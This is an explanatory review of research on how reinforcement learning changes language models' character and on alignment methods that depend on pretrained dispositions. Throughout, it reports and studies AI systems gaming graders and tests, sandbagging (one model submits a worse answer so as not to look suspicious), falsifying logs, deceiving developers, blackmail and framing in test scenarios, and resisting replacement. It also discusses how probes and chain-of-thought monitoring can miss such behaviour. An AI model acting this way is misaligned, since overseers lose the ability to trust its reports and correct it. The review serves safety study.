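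Correcting mistakes as they appear works well with current agents, and Byrnes expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent can plan around the correction, for example by hiding its intentions or copying itself to another computer. Developers could leave less room for such schemes by rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, but they would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

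Byrnes still thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, because human brains also learn from rewards and many people care about one another. He is trying to figure out how the human one works.

His criticism applies less directly to language models. He assumes that programmers must write the reward as code, but language model developers often have another model grade the output against instructions in ordinary language. Such a grader can use human concepts that a list of measurements would miss. It can also be fooled, so the problem of rewarding only what the grader can detect remains.

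### Alignment over time in AI 2027

AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes dilution within language models. In the scenario, RL for agency (training to complete long tasks independently) eventually uses more compute than pretraining.

The fictional company OpenBrain starts with a pretrained model that can simulate many authors. Alignment training gives the model, Agent-3, a fixed identity as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Agency training then distorts that identity. The model's concept of honesty narrows until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie, and it begins to accept lying when a task requires it. It also learns to gather resources and flatter people because these habits help it do its job. Over time it stops reasoning about why they help, and they become goals in themselves.

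OpenBrain trains the next model, Agent-4, mostly by having large groups of copies carry out long, difficult projects. Agent-4's main drives concern working code, efficient use of resources, knowledge and power. It deliberately deceives OpenBrain and holds back on research that might expose it.

In Byrnes's pie charts, RL makes some existing behaviors more common than others. In AI 2027, the assistant's values change while the words for them stay the same. Asking Agent-3 whether it values honesty could therefore miss the change, because Agent-3 might say yes but mean something narrower by "honesty".

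A commenter asked Marks and colleagues how the AI 2027 scenario differs from the persona selection model, suggesting that in the scenario more RL distorts the existing persona rather than switching to a new one. A defender of the persona selection model replied that the scenario's early stages matched it, but that it was unclear whether the later goals belonged to the Assistant or to the network behind it. The commenter said the later goals were still the Assistant's, but that the distinction breaks down as the model becomes less of a text predictor. The two agreed to describe the result as something descended from the Assistant that looks less and less like any character in the pretraining data.

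Researchers could look for this kind of change by saving checkpoints during agency training and testing which statements each one treats as dishonest, in its answers and in its internal activity. If the boundary between honest and dishonest statements didn't move as RL compute grew, that would be evidence against the scenario. Either a distorted Assistant or a separate, alien agent could produce power-seeking behavior, so that behavior alone wouldn't show which was responsible.

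## What models trained with more reinforcement learning do

Researchers have used checkpoints that OpenAI kept from o3's training to study how the model changed as RL went on. Because the checkpoints all come from one run on one base model, comparing them isolates the effect of RL far better than comparing finished products, which also differ in size, data and character training.

### Attention to the test

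OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a part of o3's RL training that targeted only capabilities and came before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran checkpoints from this period through alignment tests from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI. In one test, the model records readings above a permitted limit and faces penalties unless it falsifies the log. In another, it learns that a high score on a quiz will block its deployment.

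On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run, although RL had included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. The model also reasoned more often, on both kinds of test, about who might be scoring or watching the attempt. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call any such reasoning metagaming, after tabletop players who use knowledge from outside the story.

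In the log test, metagaming rose while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer chains of thought don't explain the increase. Incentives did matter in the quiz test, where the model's mentions of being evaluated became more frequent when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would.

RL made o3 think more about graders, and a human-like character might well do the same, since students think about examiners too. The model's conduct is harder to interpret. In many of these tests it often misbehaved from the start, and the rate stayed similar or rose. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case in which it took on the kind of villainous persona that emergent misalignment can bring out, and successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very rare.

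Later training, including alignment training, had uneven effects:

| Test | Metagaming, end of capability RL → released o3 | Misaligned actions, same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |

The model may have improved on the log test because it now behaves well for good reasons, or because it has stopped writing down its other reasons. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

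### Siding with the grader

A model that tries to please its grader and a model that tries to do what its developers want will behave identically as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders prefer single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If f is the use of double quotation marks, the measure is:

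gap = logit(rate of f when only the grader wants f) − logit(rate of f when only the leaders want f)

Here logit(p) = log(p ÷ (1 − p)), and a positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers repeated the test with other coding habits, and with users or European law in place of OpenAI's leaders. They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but often failed to show that the user-pleasing model favored users over the grader.

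Across four checkpoints of o3's capability training, the average gap in favor of the grader grew against every other authority the researchers tested. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so a better ability to absorb documents does not alone explain the growth. The trend was strong on some coding tests and uncertain on others.

The researchers then used the same method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

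| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. But the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when it expected honesty to be rewarded. RL had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward, rather than simply making it less honest. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

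This supports Byrnes's worry that a rule against lying can turn into a rule against getting caught. It doesn't show that the model had become less human-like, because some people also keep promises only when their boss values them. RL could have selected that kind of character from the pretraining data or created a new drive to earn reward, and the experiment doesn't show which. These checkpoints had also received no safety training, so the rates don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

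### More RL on an open model

Outsiders can run similar tests on OLMo 3's public checkpoints. Two versions of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model share a base model and training data, but the later one received about three more weeks of outcome-reward RL. On safety tests, the later version's output referred to a possible evaluation about twice as often as the earlier version's.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) tracks how often these remarks appear at different stages of training, using 444 prompts from safety benchmarks. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's chains of thought contained one. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate sharply, and preference training lowered it again. Outcome-reward RL then increased it by about 1.5 times on average.

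The jump during fine-tuning probably came from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the example answers and mentioned a possible test in 21% of its answers to a large set of safety prompts. A habit that R1 may have acquired through RL therefore reached OLMo before OLMo's own RL began. The measure is also loose because, as a reader of the post pointed out, some of the remarks only suggest that the user might be testing the AI's boundaries, which is a reasonable suspicion when someone asks for something harmful.

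It is unclear how much this awareness changes behavior. In the study that first compared the two OLMo versions, the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in attempts that mentioned evaluation. But some prompts make models more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared attempts at the same question, the effect seemed to grow during RL but varied a lot. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which models scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work, even though the models never mentioned a test.

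Other traits changed less, including those that Nguyen and Moskvoretskii and colleagues tracked in OLMo. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well OLMo judges sources. Between fine-tuning and the end of the longer RL run, its score for telling coherent methods from incoherent ones rose from 0.44 to 0.61, but its score for spotting fabricated statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06.

### Honesty across repeated runs

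Checkpoints from a single run can't show whether a second run would turn out the same. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 20 times with the same recipe. The model had to combine four numbers to reach a target. They first fine-tuned it to admit when it had failed, then ran 300 steps of RL that rewarded only correct solutions, with no KL penalty.

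The 20 models ended up about equally skilled, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems. But the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, compared with 68% before RL, and half of the runs finished above the starting level. Outcome-reward RL therefore hardly reduced honesty on average, but made any one model's honesty unpredictable.

Very small differences were enough to cause this. In one test, Feng and colleagues changed only how the program divided each batch of data, which leaves the mathematics the same but alters the rounding. Across six settings, the models admitted between 19% and 85% of their failures. In another test, they restarted training ten times from one saved state halfway through a run and changed only the randomness of later rollouts. The share of failures admitted ranged from 11% to 88%, although that was the widest spread in eight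 such tests.

The researchers found the same instability in a phrase with no moral content. They trained the model to say "Thanks for the question" in some answers, with no rule for when. After RL, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, it still followed the rule perfectly after RL in 19 of 20 runs. A disposition may therefore be more likely to survive RL if training ties it to a clear cue than if it is only a general tendency.

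The candid and evasive models both behave like recognizable people, but no character trait explains why a rounding error determines which one training produces. These results are also a reason for caution about o3, because most of the detailed evidence comes from one run. OpenAI does report that metagaming also increased in more recent runs. Reasoning about graders may be more consistent across runs because it helps a model earn reward, whereas nothing in Feng's reward directly favored or penalized an admission.

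The instability also appeared in a second small model, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and in a 32-billion-parameter one that the researchers prompted to admit failure. Skill also varied more in the two larger models, though. A penalty for moving away from the starting model on failed attempts made honesty much more consistent. It reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's skill somewhat but slightly improved the 7-billion-parameter model's.

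### Training in environments that reward cheating

After Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also misbehaved in other ways. Outsiders could not tell how much this depended on Claude itself or on Anthropic's private training methods. Golechha, Black and Bloom (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

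The researchers used two sizes of OLMo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. The models worked on programming contest problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the instructions and told the model not to use them. In another, the model learned about them from about 70,000 synthetic documents before RL. As a control, they ran the same RL with the loopholes closed.

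When the loopholes were in the instructions, every model learned to cheat under most of the KL penalties tested. With the documents, both OLMo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models did not. But cheating led to wider misalignment much less reliably. With the documents, the average rate of misaligned behavior across six tests was 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, and about 6% in two runs of the larger OLMo.

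More than four fifths of the highest figure comes from one of the six tests, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. The control run of the 7-billion-parameter model also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the effect of cheating was clear only in the larger OLMo. But the synthetic documents had already increased the larger model's misalignment before RL began. In a third version, which used both the documents and the instructions, the larger GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

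In Anthropic's experiment, instructions that permitted cheating removed the wider effects. Golechha and colleagues got unclear results with such instructions, and the runs that used them produced the most misaligned behavior on two tests. The team also fine-tuned the larger OLMo on insecure code, the original method for producing emergent misalignment, and its average rate of misaligned behavior rose by only about 4 points. Small open models may generalize less from bad behavior than larger ones do.

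Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that others had trained to reward-hack, and found that both had become more attentive to graders in general. The reward-hacking version of the larger GPT-OSS model shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points, compared with 2 for the unmodified version, so the same kind of training can affect two base models very differently.

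The worst cases fit the persona account better than the idea of an alien optimizer, because cheating and blaming a colleague is a very human kind of wrongdoing. The inconsistent results are harder to reconcile with the persona account, and they add to the evidence against its strict Bayesian version.

### Comparisons between released models

Developers and outside testers also report what finished models do, but these reports are weak evidence about the effect of RL in particular. For Composer 2.5, Cursor created many tasks by deleting a feature from working software and asking the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing interface.

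A resourceful programmer might do the same, and it's hardly dishonest if nobody has ruled it out. Composer 2 and 2.5 share a base model, so comparing their cheating rates could come close to isolating the effect of later training, but Cursor doesn't report them. It also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the newer model, so that model had more chances to find a loophole.

Højmark and colleagues collect similar reports about newer models. METR, an organization that tests leading AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In one standard agent set-up, METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated. The detected rate depends on both how often a model cheats and how well METR can detect it.

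In one case from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that, as training went on, the model's internal activity increasingly distinguished environments that were easy to cheat in from those that weren't. Unspoken reasoning about graders also increased. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. Thinking about the grader therefore helped the model earn reward, which is a reason to expect more of it as RL continues.

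*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that internal signs that models distinguish tests from ordinary use increase with model size according to a power law. This complicates comparisons between products, because a newer model that is both larger and more heavily trained with RL could be more aware of tests for either reason.

Some behavior of RL-trained models is also evidence against the idea that RL removes human character. Marks and colleagues cite transcripts in which o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made a mistake while copying a number from the screen by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why people crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". If RL discourages such claims only where they reduce reward, o3's claims either reduced its reward little or increased it, for instance by persuading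 a grader that o3 had checked its work.

No published study appears to have taken one base model, increased outcome-reward RL in large steps until RL compute exceeded pretraining compute, and measured the model's character at each step over several repeated runs. Nobody seems to have compared equal amounts of RL on familiar human work and on tasks that no person does, or to have changed the pretraining text while also increasing reasoning RL. Without such experiments, researchers can say that some behaviors change during RL, but not what ratio of RL to pretraining compute would make a disposition disappear.

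### Readable reasoning

RL can also change how a model writes its reasoning. R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, compare this to the way bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence, and are unsure whether it counts as a departure from human language.

The o3 checkpoints developed their own vocabulary. According to OpenAI, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be judging the model. Researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for many things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. People similarly call any vacuum cleaner a hoover, but human jargon usually develops among people who need to understand each other, whereas nobody needs to understand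 a chain of thought during outcome-reward RL.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 found reasoning stranger than jargon, with passages of broken phrases and stray punctuation that included fragments such as "Ear illusions." Jose (2025), cited by Sullivan and Koller, found that removing illegible passages from the reasoning of leading models made the models perform considerably worse. The passages may carry meaning for the model or just give it more steps in which to compute. Either way, they are the hardest evidence to reconcile with an account in which RL only selects among human-like characters, because hardly anyone in the pretraining data thinks aloud like that. Marks and colleagues allow that their account may not cover the chain of thought.

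Sullivan and Koller also offer a mathematical argument. They define a model's language drift as its average KL divergence from human language, over both the reasoning and the answer:

drift = average over prompts of KL(human text ‖ model)

They prove that supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples limits this drift, while outcome-reward RL does not. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning to keep improving their models.

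The second proof supports a weaker conclusion, because the definition also counts correct answers as drift. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a model that gets it wrong once in a thousand attempts has a drift of at least 0.4 nats, and one that gets it wrong once in a million has at least 1.1. A model that never gets it wrong has infinite drift, even if it explains every step in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people can't solve, correct answers after human-like wrong reasoning would mean that the words had changed meaning. But a model could also write new, correct reasoning in ordinary language, as people do when they solve a problem for the first time.

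Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics, five times with RL and five times by fine-tuning on worked solutions. Other models then read part of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed which answer it would lead to. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from the RL-trained versions was harder to follow, even among checkpoints with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

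Qwen's base model could already solve about 61% of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. The Llama and Gemma base models could solve only about 8% and 3%, so they had more to learn. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when RL has to teach a new ability, but not when it only elicits an existing one. The result fits this explanation, but it covers only one dataset and three models with no more than 1.5 billion parameters. It also compares the RL-trained models with models that had just been trained on readable solutions, so it doesn't show how far RL moved the reasoning from the base model's.

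Separate RL runs from the same Llama or Gemma base also produced models that had more trouble following each other's reasoning than fine-tuned versions did. The runs seem to have diverged, much as the models in Feng's experiment differed in their honesty. If this also happens in large models, developers can't assume that two models with the same training will understand each other's reasoning.

Keeping a model's language human-like may not keep its reasoning truthful. Golechha and colleagues compared two runs of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo that differed only in their KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its base. The models cheated at similar rates, but the one with the penalty was much more likely to work towards a legitimate solution in its chain of thought and then cheat anyway. People do something similar when they give respectable reasons for things they do for other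 reasons. Two runs can't establish that the penalty caused the difference, but if it did, it could preserve the appearance of human reasoning while making that reasoning a worse guide to what the model does.

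## Alignment methods that rely on pretrained dispositions

Several alignment methods rely on what models learn from human text. Developers add documents about well-behaved AIs to the training data, train models towards a chosen character, change what a rewarded act implies about that character, and monitor reasoning and concepts that people can recognize. Each method depends on a different part of what pretraining provides, so heavy RL could stop one from working without affecting another.

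### Good role models in the training text

A model can pick up a behavior from a description of it. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Descriptions of AI in general might work the same way. If most AIs in the training text scheme against people, a model may generalize that trait to its own character, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs might correct this.

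Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this on four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The training data for one model was ordinary text, and for another it was text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and acted badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

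Each test question described a dilemma and offered two actions. The misaligned one would help an AI pursue almost any bad goal, for example by letting it avoid shutdown. Some questions had matching synthetic documents, while others, based on a textbook, had none. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
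|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% may reflect confusion as much as bad intentions. Confusion can't explain the drop to 9%. The benefit also carried over to questions without matching documents.

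All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good role models chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with bad role models also behaved better than the ordinary one, so those examples did no lasting harm when spread throughout training.

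Developers can add documents that depict good role models late in base training. Adding half a billion tokens of these documents at the very end worked almost as well as spreading ten times as many throughout. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 15.2% with the late documents and 13.2% with the documents spread throughout. The average score on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, though each condition had only one training run, so chance may explain part of the drop.

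In a follow-up with a model similar to o4-mini, OpenAI used outcome-reward RL, which Tice and colleagues had not. It trained one copy of the model on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. They reached similar scores in science and programming.

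On the questions from the original study, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In open-ended conversations, the models given either kind of document behaved at least as well as the untreated copy, and on most tests the kind of document made little difference. In agent tasks, such as one that gives the model an incentive to falsify a log, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

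This doesn't show that RL erased the role models. The documents may never have affected the model's conduct as an agent, in which case RL had nothing to erase. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may have helped by making AI misconduct a more prominent subject for the model. Other studies have also found that documents work best when followed by demonstrations of good conduct, which this experiment didn't include.

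On every conversation test except one about blackmail, the models behaved better as RL went on, although no reward targeted good behavior. This is evidence against the idea that outcome-reward RL generally makes character worse. Outside the original questions, additional RL made more difference than the documents did.

### Constitutions and character training

Developers can also describe the character they want in a document, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), and train a model to match it. Marks and colleagues see the constitution partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character for models to draw on. Human text offers few examples of people or fictional characters who are comfortable with being switched off or with having no lasting memory.

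Character training relies on how traits occur together in human text. Developers can demonstrate good behavior in only a small sample of situations, so they need the model to infer the rest of the character. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents can steer this inference. They trained two copies of a small Llama base model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a belief in affordable goods, and the other's to pro-American values.

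Both copies then learned from the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first preferred affordable options in art and transport, while the second favored pro-American positions in politics.

The same method reduced serious misconduct in a test where an AI that handles a company's email learns that it may be replaced. The AI can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. Li and colleagues trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents about how an AI should think about its own survival, then on demonstrations of good behavior in ordinary conversations. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on demonstrations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, only reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

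With many more demonstrations, the second model did about equally well with or without the documents, because its rate of misconduct was already close to zero without them. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit might not last under compute-heavy reasoning post-training, but finding out would require a harder test. All of this training was fine-tuning rather than RL.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that training on examples of good conduct reduced misconduct much more when the examples included reasons. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation, in situations much like those in the tests, lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

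Conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice were even more efficient. Training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the tests. The model apparently learned something about ethical judgment that it could apply to its own situation.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained versions of a smaller Claude model on documents about the constitution before RL. These versions kept their advantage over one trained without the documents throughout RL. But this RL rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. The experiment didn't test whether the advantage would last through a long run that rewarded only working code.

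#### Before, during or after task RL

Developers can continue character training while they reward task success. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed a small share of conversations that reward beneficial traits into ordinary RL data, and the model improved on most alignment tests. When prompts told it to adopt a harmful persona, it also resisted more than a model with the same amount of ordinary RL. Prompts that encouraged helpful answers worked equally well on both models, so the added conversations had not simply made the first model harder to instruct.

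Another test compared two models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, only one of which had first undergone beneficial-trait RL. That model's behavior outside medicine deteriorated far less. Since the other model had no RL, the protection may have come from RL in general rather than from the beneficial traits it trained.

Character training after task RL can also have large effects, but they may be uneven. Later training of o3, which included alignment training, almost eliminated the falsified logs, but the model misbehaved more often in the quiz test. Training character first carries a different risk, that later task RL will make the trained behavior unpredictable, as Feng and colleagues found with a habit of admitting failure.

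Mixing character training with task RL looks safest on this evidence, because the model keeps receiving corrections while task rewards change it. But no published study appears to have compared giving the same model the same character training before, during or after the same task RL. *Open Character Training* (2025) would make this comparison easier for outsiders because it provides public code for character training, which it demonstrates with 11 personas in three open-weight models. These personas were more robust than ones created by prompting or by adjusting a model's internal activity.

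### Inoculation prompting

Some RL tasks reward cheating despite their designers' efforts to prevent it. Inoculation prompting changes the training instructions so that cheating no longer implies bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

In the earlier Bayesian example, one piece of insecure code raised the malicious character's share from 1% to about 32%. If the user had asked for the security hole, and every character would have complied equally often, the share would have stayed at 1%. The method therefore works only if the model treats its training as evidence about a character. If RL only strengthened rewarded actions, with no character involved, changing what those actions implied would make no difference.

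Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ordinary rewards. If a developer wants a model to keep its instructions private, rewarding it for claiming not to know them also rewards a character who lies. The developer can avoid this by rewarding the model for saying that it can't share them.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested inoculation on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases, so the model could pass only by cheating. The instructions described the available tricks. By the end of training, models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also became more misaligned on other tests, including scenarios that invited them to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but were about as well behaved elsewhere as models that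 had never learned to cheat.

Golechha, Black and Bloom found no clear benefit from inoculation in their open models. In a discussion of the results, they agreed that low rates of misconduct and wide margins of error made it hard to draw a conclusion. The positive results therefore come from Anthropic's experiment with Claude and from one Llama model.

#### Inoculation in advance

Inoculation prompts have to be present during the training they protect against. Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents beforehand could provide the same protection. They trained the Llama model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find and fix flaws. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged, and judged its own cheating less harshly.

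But when this model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. Tice and colleagues likewise found that good role models in the training text did not prevent emergent misalignment.

Documents did work when the link they taught was new. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After RL taught this copy to cheat, it appealed to consequences more often when justifying its answers to moral questions. The same RL without the documents had no such effect.

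Jose and Stastny suggest that 200 million tokens of documents can add an association but can't override one that a model learned from a far larger pretraining corpus. If so, the link between cheating and malice is a pretrained disposition that survived both the documents and the RL, which in this case was harmful. The experiment also shows that a model's statements about a subject can change while what it learns from later training stays the same.

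These results don't show how inoculation would perform with far more RL. The runs lasted only 24 steps. Once nearly every attempt succeeded by cheating, nearly all earned the same reward and the model almost stopped changing, so a longer run on the same problems would have taught it little more.

Inoculation also has limits that don't depend on the amount of RL. The prompts can make a model start cheating sooner, and complex traits seem to need specific prompts, so developers have to know roughly what they are guarding against. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it behind triggers in the context. A model might then pass ordinary tests and misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger.

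### Readable reasoning and human concepts

Monitoring a chain of thought works only if the model reasons in words people can follow and uses them in roughly their normal sense. RL has already made some models' reasoning harder to understand. Developers can reward readability, as DeepSeek did for R1, though this slightly reduced the model's performance. Rewarding reasoning that sounds well-intentioned is riskier, because the model may learn to leave any bad intentions out of its chain of thought.

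Li and colleagues offer a way to avoid that risk. Training a model on their documents and then on demonstrations without written-out reasoning reduced misconduct more than training it only on demonstrations with such reasoning. Developers might therefore be able to improve a model's conduct without training on its chain of thought, which would remain better evidence of what the model is doing.

Researchers can also look for human concepts inside the network. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that gives the model's internal activity a score:

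score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values measure the model's activity at one point in a text. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high when, for example, someone in the text is deceiving another person. They can then check whether the score also rises while the Assistant is speaking.

This works only if the model uses the same internal pattern for its own deception as for human deception. Marks and colleagues expect it often will, because reusing what it learned about people is an easy way to earn reward. They predict dangerous behavior will come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Pretraining text contains many examples of these traits, which researchers can use to locate them. Anthropic already probes models for traits such as deception and awareness of being evaluated before releasing them.

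If RL produced a form of deception with a new internal pattern, a probe trained on human deception could miss it. The developer might then be reassured by the low score, because an honest model would also score low. When a role model or a constitution fails, by contrast, testers at least have a chance of noticing bad behavior.

Developers can partly guard against this by making the RL-trained model deceive someone in a controlled test and checking whether the old probe detects it. If it doesn't, they can train a new probe on those examples. This covers only the kinds of deception they know how to produce.

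### Holding a model near its base

The safeguards described so far use pretrained dispositions without directly protecting them. A KL penalty protects them, but it penalizes all changes, including improvements, and measures change only on the training tasks.

A KL penalty may also be too weak to stop cheating. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, most models learned to cheat even under the largest penalty, with β = 0.02. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of attempts before training and in all of them afterwards. The KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, so the penalty is 0.02 × 4.6, or about 0.09. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, far more than the penalty, although the comparison isn't exact because training programs rescale rewards.

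The penalty also did not reliably prevent wider misalignment. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo's average misalignment rate was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with the largest one. In another comparison, the penalized model was less misaligned, but its reasoning was also less faithful to what it did. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that cheats without reasoning about it may have memorized the trick, which could explain why the cheating spread less to other behavior.

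Another safeguard is to keep training on human text during RL, so that the model maximizes:

average reward + γ × average log p(next token of human text)

Here γ sets the weight given to the text. OpenAI used a mixture of this kind in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to limit drops in performance on standard language benchmarks. Making text a tenth of all tokens adds only about 8% to the compute, by the earlier rule of thumb for counting operations.

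However, it may not protect what matters most for alignment. The text keeps the model good at predicting documents, but the Assistant's behavior can change without harming that ability. Finished models already continue ordinary documents much as their base models do, even though they behave very differently in conversations.

Developers can also limit RL or interleave it with other training. They might alternate blocks of task RL with blocks of character training, or return to the base model and train it on filtered solutions from the RL-trained model, as DeepSeek did with R1. The second approach discards the changes RL made to the weights, but the solutions can still pass on habits that RL produced. The table lists the available evidence on each safeguard's drawbacks.

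| Safeguard | Effect on task performance |
|---|---|
| KL penalty throughout RL | The GLM-5 team found that its model improved faster without one |
| KL penalty on failed attempts only | Feng and colleagues saw some loss of skill in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a slight gain in a 7-billion-parameter one |
| Human text mixed into RL | No published figure seems to exist for outcome-reward RL in a leading reasoning model |
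| A tenth as much RL | By Ord's comparison of o1 and o3, the model needs about three times as many tokens to reach the same scores |
| Return to the base model and train on filtered solutions | R1's intermediate version scored 78.1% on AIME, against 74.0% for the RL-trained model that wrote its reasoning examples |

These figures come from very different models, and none of the studies measured how much character each safeguard preserved for a given loss of performance. Developers would need that comparison to choose between the safeguards.

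### What developers can repeat or scale up

Some methods can scale with task RL. If character training keeps a fixed share of the RL data, it grows tenfold when RL does. Developers can also write new inoculation prompts for new tasks. Character training is more likely to be limited by its grader than by the amount of data, since models can learn to exploit a grader that judges character more easily than one that checks an answer key.

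Developers can apply other methods after RL, such as training the model on more documents about good conduct, demonstrating that conduct again, or fitting new probes. They can't apply inoculation afterwards, because by then the model has already generalized from the rewards. Once RL has changed what a chain of thought means, there is also no obvious way to restore the original meaning except by returning to an earlier checkpoint.

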